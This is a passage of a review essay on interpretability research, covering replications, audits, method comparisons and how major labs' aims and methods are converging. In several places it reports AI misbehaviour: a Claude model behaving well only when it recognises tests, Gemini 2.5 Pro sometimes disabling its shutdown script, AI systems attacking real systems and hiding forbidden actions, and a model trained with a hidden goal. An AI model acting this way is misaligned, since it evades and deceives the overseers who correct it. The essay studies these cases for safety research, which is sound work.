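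The replication greatly extended the result, but the effect was no clearer in large models than in small ones. The replicators therefore doubt the most striking interpretation, that the effect involves metacognition, or thinking about one's own thoughts. They suspect that the instruction simply marks the sentence as important, so that attention heads carry the word's meaning into it. Lindsey suggested such a mechanism in the original paper, but nobody has traced it yet.

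Other researchers had a similar experience with a second claim of Lindsey's, that Claude sometimes notices when an experimenter adds a concept to its activations. *Introspection or confusion?* easily reproduced the effect in small open models but attributes it to noise from the intervention. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found no case in that much larger model meeting Lindsey's strict definition. It also cites Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who found that large open models can sense that something is wrong without identifying the concept. These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Lederman and Mahowald's result could count as introspection under a definition that doesn't require the model to name the concept. More runs would improve the estimates but would not settle which definition to use.

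### Audits and refutations

Lan and colleagues propose a permanent public platform for checks like these, where researchers could post replications, negative results and partial findings, and revise their comments at any time. Such results often get lost. Lan and colleagues mention a forum comment in which a researcher tested the Mary and John circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the effect that the original measure had suggested. Contributors to the platform would build a public record of reviews, which might one day count in hiring. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and software would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on.

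The paper gives an invented example of an error an auditor might catch. Researchers claim to have found the components that make a medical model label a patient "urgent", because restoring those components raises the probability of that label from, say, 20 to 40 per cent. But the probability of "non-urgent" might also have risen from 20 to 40 per cent, because the model now gives less weight to irrelevant words. The components would then have had no effect on the choice between the two labels. An auditor who compared the labels' scores directly would reject the claim, even if the rest of the study was sound.

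Lan and colleagues reject the objection that practical success is enough, because a team still has to define success, and a steering method that does well on one benchmark may fail in real use. They say that guidelines should set only a minimum, and that auditors can report how uncertain a claim is instead of passing or failing it. This is their reply to concerns that rules would discourage new ideas or that good practice is too hard to define. They also expect broad techniques such as activation patching to outlast the rapid changes in the field.

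Lan and colleagues are less convincing when they answer the objection that standards are premature. They argue that early drafts will expose disagreements and that a bigger field would be harder to organise. But they already take a side in their sample definitions, where a feature is a component of a high-level causal model. Someone who uses the word for an entry in a learned dictionary would have to change their vocabulary before the audit began. Rules about random seeds, untrained networks and alternative ways to disable components don't depend on how a feature is defined, so the field could adopt them first. Participation is a bigger obstacle. The platform has no users yet, and MIAME, which they cite as a precedent, met with poor compliance even with official backing from journals.

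Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against three scientific standards: whether their claims can be proved wrong, whether they hold up across runs and changes in the data, and whether they predict behaviour in new conditions. One of the four, the concept bottleneck model, is a network that developers train to base its decisions on concepts chosen by experts. "Attention" refers to explanations based on which words a model attends to.

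| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The low rating for sparse autoencoders is based partly on a 2024 study in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text. The ratings are the team's own judgements, made without a scoring procedure, and they don't cover neurons, circuits or parameter components. Probing is rated "yes" even though probes can reliably find patterns in random networks, which shows that a reproducible method can still give wrong results.

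A more direct way to change incentives would be to publish criticism at the most prestigious venues. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine-learning conferences add a "Refutations and Critiques" track and included a sample submission criticising a paper chosen for an oral presentation at ICLR that year. The nearest step so far appears to be the small reproducibility track that NeurIPS added in 2026, which is broader than the proposal because it is also open to papers confirming earlier results.

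That breadth is probably an advantage. *Principles for Meta-Science* compares looking for bad papers to looking for haunted houses, because people told to find either will come back with convincing stories. A track that accepted only refutations would encourage unfounded ones, much as journals that accept only positive results encourage false positives.

### Conflicts of results and conflicts of ontologies

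Replication works best when two teams make different claims about the same measurement. It can also undermine an ontology by removing the evidence for it, as Cammarata tried to do when he re-examined the car circuit in InceptionV1. It helps less when both sides accept the measurements but disagree about what they mean.

Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. One researcher says that the neuron detects doctors, which would be evidence of bias, and another says that it detects men, which would not. Both explanations fit every sentence like those in the training data, so repeating the experiment on such sentences can't settle the disagreement. Only a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job can. The dispute over permutation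 networks was similar, because interventions that seemed to support the coset account gave the same results where that account could not apply.

Researchers who want to settle a conflict between ontologies therefore need experiments for which the ontologies predict different results, and they can find them through adversarial collaboration. Those who favour neurons as the unit of analysis and those who favour learned features could choose one layer of an open model and select features that each combine several neurons. Before any tests, both sides would record whether they expect silencing those neurons one at a time to weaken one behaviour or several. A third team would then run the tests on the model and on untrained copies of it.

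The two sides would first have to agree on how to tell one behaviour from another, which might take longer than the experiment. Like the consciousness researchers, they might get a mixed result, with learned features doing better for some concepts and neurons for others. That would still be progress, because a list of cases would replace a general argument about what networks are made of. If the two sides could not think of any test on which their predictions differed, replication could not show which side was right, and they would have good reason to work on translating between their accounts instead.

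## Whether research groups are converging on aims, methods or units

Rival groups are more likely to run joint tests if they want the same things from interpretability. In 2025 and 2026 two of the largest groups, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, changed their aims and moved closer together. They could do that and still disagree about what a network is made of, because groups can converge in three separate ways:

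- They share an aim if their published strategies name the same kind of result as success, such as catching a deceptive model or explaining a whole network.
- They share methods and tests if more than one group reports results on the same task with the same baselines.
- They share a unit of analysis if their latest findings concern the same kind of item, or if someone has translated one kind into the other.

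### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in an early progress update that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team reported a test of whether SAEs were useful for a practical task. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful user requests. They expected SAE features to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier using only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

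The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from different datasets. The team added jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that bypass a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful requests, and kept two of the jailbreaks for the final test. It also turned some harmful-sounding prompts into harmless tasks, for example by asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

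The baseline was an ordinary linear probe, which was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAEs did worse:

- A classifier that used one SAE feature could not even fit the training data.
- With about 20 features, a classifier fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.
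- A linear probe did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations than on the activations themselves, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

The SAEs did help the team find flaws in the data, such as formatting differences between the datasets. The team corrected these flaws before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes slightly.

The team then cut back its basic research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues say that these results alone would not have justified the decision, and point to other disappointing results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. Not all of that evidence was independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the team's project and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which matched several apparent successes of SAEs with simpler methods. The steering results came from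 AxBench, which a separate team built.

### Aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped pursuing the complete reverse engineering of networks. The team would now choose problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence safe, and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for those problems on today's models. It was disappointed with progress towards full explanations, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Another reason for the change was that newer models behaved in ways more relevant to safety.

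Its main example came from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it.

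Anthropic announced a similar change a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are now to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also plans basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

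Lindsey gives several reasons, including the need to monitor models and investigate their misbehaviour. Developers can currently catch some problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but this may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to investigate what a model was "thinking" at the time.

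Google DeepMind and Anthropic therefore now share a working aim. They probably shared a longer-term one all along, since Google DeepMind says it had always hoped that reverse engineering would eventually make AI safer. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* also sets out a practical aim, using interpretability to steer how models train, but the company still expects to get there by understanding networks in detail. Cammarata wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running many of the experiments.

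OpenAI has no single public position. Its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) described models the company had trained to work in simpler, more traceable steps, and called the project "a very ambitious bet" and a complement to the study of ordinary networks. A few days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, though he said he was not speaking for his team. The ambitious programme evidently still attracts commercial interest. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

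It is hard to say how many people have adopted the practical aim. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. But it lists both Lee Sharkey, who develops parameter decomposition, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the category seems to cover people with quite different plans.

### Methods and tests

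Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use simple methods when these work. The direction that Lindsey's team subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 came from one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. Google DeepMind did not need to look inside the network to study why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. It always complied when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority.

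The two groups use tests differently, though. Google DeepMind recommends about two weeks of free exploration, followed by a search for an objective task that can confirm the findings. Lindsey's team finds such tasks more useful at the end of a project than during it. One project that Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the model's usual character, and only then could they test whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can justify exploring for longer because it has early access to new models, where there is more left to discover.

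Goodfire is further from convergence. Cammarata reports a rough figure for how many neurons are interpretable, but does not think a single score is very important and is wary of applying one standard to every neuron. His disagreement with Google DeepMind would therefore be hard to settle by ranking their methods on one scale.

An exercise by Marks and colleagues is a better candidate for a shared test. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked teams to find it. Teams could use any unit of analysis. But Google DeepMind notes that the teams also received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so a team could succeed through clever searching without understanding the model.

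Researchers already make direct comparisons within narrower areas. In October 2026 Anthropic published the J++ lens, an improved version of the Jacobian lens. The original averages over many positions in the text, some of which contribute mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. Its developers tested it against the original and another variant, the R-lens, and found that it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Such comparisons help people choose between lenses, but not between a lens and a neuron-level account.

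### Units

Anthropic's publications used several units within a year. In November 2025 Anthropic used dictionary features to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly after the user stated a harmful purpose. The model answered all 129 questions correctly without such a statement and 48.1 per cent of them correctly with one. Suppressing one "refusal" feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. In May 2026 Anthropic was studying how to predict which features can steer a model. It published work on the J-space in July and on the J++ lens in October.

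Google DeepMind has changed its emphasis without proposing a new unit. Its successes since then have mostly relied on trained directions or on no internal unit. It still considers SAEs useful for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for, and it announced Gemma Scope 2 three weeks after publishing its pragmatic vision.

Neurons have gained support elsewhere. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire defend them as a way to study a model directly instead of through a learned substitute. At the non-profit laboratory Transluce, Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons about as compact as those made of dictionary features. OpenAI's sparse-circuits project changes the network, so its circuits may not have close equivalents in ordinary models. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), by researchers at Oxford, is less committed to any of these units. It says that neurons often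 have several meanings and that not all SAE features are interpretable or useful. It suggests that researchers may need to rethink the units, or let people question and edit models in ordinary language.

These changes also roughly test the incentive explanation. If researchers propose new units mainly to earn credit for novelty, they should propose fewer when their group rewards practical results. Google DeepMind fits this prediction, but Anthropic does not, since it introduced the J-space while it was moving towards practical work. However, Anthropic may have needed the new unit for that work, because a monitor for unspoken reasoning needs a way to read that reasoning.

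Google DeepMind admits to a bias towards "fancy" methods and tells researchers that they can contribute without inventing anything. It also advises them to look for new behaviour in the latest models and be the first to investigate it properly. Researchers who followed this advice would still be rewarded for novelty, but for new problems instead of new units.

### What practical success can settle

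One reading of the pragmatic turn is that researchers no longer need to agree on an ontology, because they can judge any method by its results. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms gain their status by solving problems that practitioners consider acute. Google DeepMind's rules for evidence fit this reading. It prefers the claim that adding a direction makes a model blackmail more often to the claim that an SAE feature "represents" awareness of being tested. Someone who doesn't believe in SAE features can still check the first claim.

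On the other reading, the change does not resolve the dispute. Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Gemma may represent harmful intent as a single concept that the SAE failed to find. Or it may have no such concept, in which case the SAE could be working correctly while the probe combines many narrower concepts. They also say it is unclear whether a network has a true set of concepts.

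The probe's score cannot show which of the two explanations is correct. Suppose one model has separate features for weapons, drugs and fraud, each either 0 or 1. A probe that adds them and flags any total above 0.5 will catch every request on those topics. A second model has a single feature for harm, and a probe on that feature also catches every request, so both probes score 100 per cent. The difference between the models matters only if a developer wants to do more than detect such requests. For example, if the developer wants the model to stop refusing legitimate questions about drugs, suppressing the drugs feature might work in the first model, but suppressing the harm feature in the second would also affect weapons and fraud.

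Ontology therefore matters less for monitoring than for changing a model or predicting what it will learn. Anthropic's new plan includes both kinds of work. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) gives an example of the second kind, the idea that training selects among circuits much as evolution selects among organisms. The essay finds that the idea's predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit. The writer first treated that question as an implementation detail but now considers it the main problem.

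A test of whether a method finds basic units has to differ from a test of whether it is useful in practice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data whose true features were known, and found that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of those features. This is more direct evidence against SAEs as a way to find basic units than their poor results on harmful requests, although real networks may not resemble the artificial data.

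Pragmatic researchers also have beliefs about what networks contain. Google DeepMind suspects that a network has some legible structure that explains the main reasons for its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect its performance. It is willing to leave the mess unexplained, while Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mess is orderly once researchers see how neurons grow during training. The two views imply different limits on how much people could ever explain, and a successful monitor would be compatible with either.

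### Objections to the pragmatic turn

Some critics think practical targets will discourage the most important discoveries. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Google DeepMind's post that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and might not have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from incremental work, which he expects to reduce the risks from AI substantially. Ngo accepted that engineering might reduce the risks but thought this would depend on luck.

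The team partly accepts the objection in the post. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do, and the team thinks some of the field should continue with it. But it believes that many researchers already prefer such work and stay too long with unproductive ideas. Neither side has good evidence about the right balance, since nobody has compared the results of similar groups that followed the two strategies.

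Academics have joined the argument. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a reply first given at a NeurIPS workshop, compares the field's situation with a period of transformation in Venetian glassmaking. Gao defends full understanding on more practical grounds, arguing that it makes what is really happening in a model much easier to work out. The hidden-concept example above supports his argument when the goal is to repair a model, but a developer who needs a monitor this year may not be able to wait for full understanding.

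A different worry is that researchers will improve their scores without learning anything. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh says researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. He also warns that a system that translates activations into words can invent the thoughts it reports. Google DeepMind shares some of this concern, and gives the example of a lie detector that passes a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", but would miss real deception. It recommends continually checking whether the task still represents the larger goal, and using tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

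Current models may also be poor stand-ins for future ones. One commenter pointed out that researchers can sometimes extract a secret from a model by writing the start of its answer, but a more capable model may learn to detect this. The commenter proposed building test models that can already detect it. Nanda agreed that this could work for a specific prediction, but prefers real models when they show the behaviour of interest, because an artificial one may have its own quirks.

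The change could also simply reflect what employers want. Google DeepMind denies that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google and says it has a lot of freedom, but it would presumably say so even if this were untrue. A better argument against this explanation is that people outside the large AI companies, including Stephen Casper and Transluce's co-founder Jacob Steinhardt, had already recommended a similar approach. Anthropic's reasons are more closely tied to its products, since it has to investigate Claude's misbehaviour, but outsiders also want to know why a model attacked a real system.

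The table compares the groups as of December 2026. The OpenAI entry covers only its sparse-circuits project, and the Transluce entry covers only its work on neuron circuits.

| Group | Working aim | Methods and tests | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Solve safety problems that current models can stand in for | Simplest method first; a separate task for each project | Trained directions; SAE features for exploration |
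| Anthropic | Detect unspoken misalignment and explain unwanted behaviour | Open exploration, then an objective check | Dictionary features, steering directions and the J-space |
| Goodfire | Understand networks in detail and use this to guide training | AI agents describe neurons, then test the descriptions by predicting activations | Neurons and circuits of neurons |
| OpenAI | Make a network's computations traceable | Train models with sparse weights | Circuits in those models |
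| Transluce | Explain particular behaviours compactly | Rank neurons by importance and compare the circuits with dictionary-based ones | Neurons |
| Potts and colleagues at Stanford | Develop deeper theory and show practical gains | Interventions and causal abstraction | Any that pass the test |
| Oxford agenda | Let users such as doctors question and correct a model | Questions and edits in ordinary language | Undecided |
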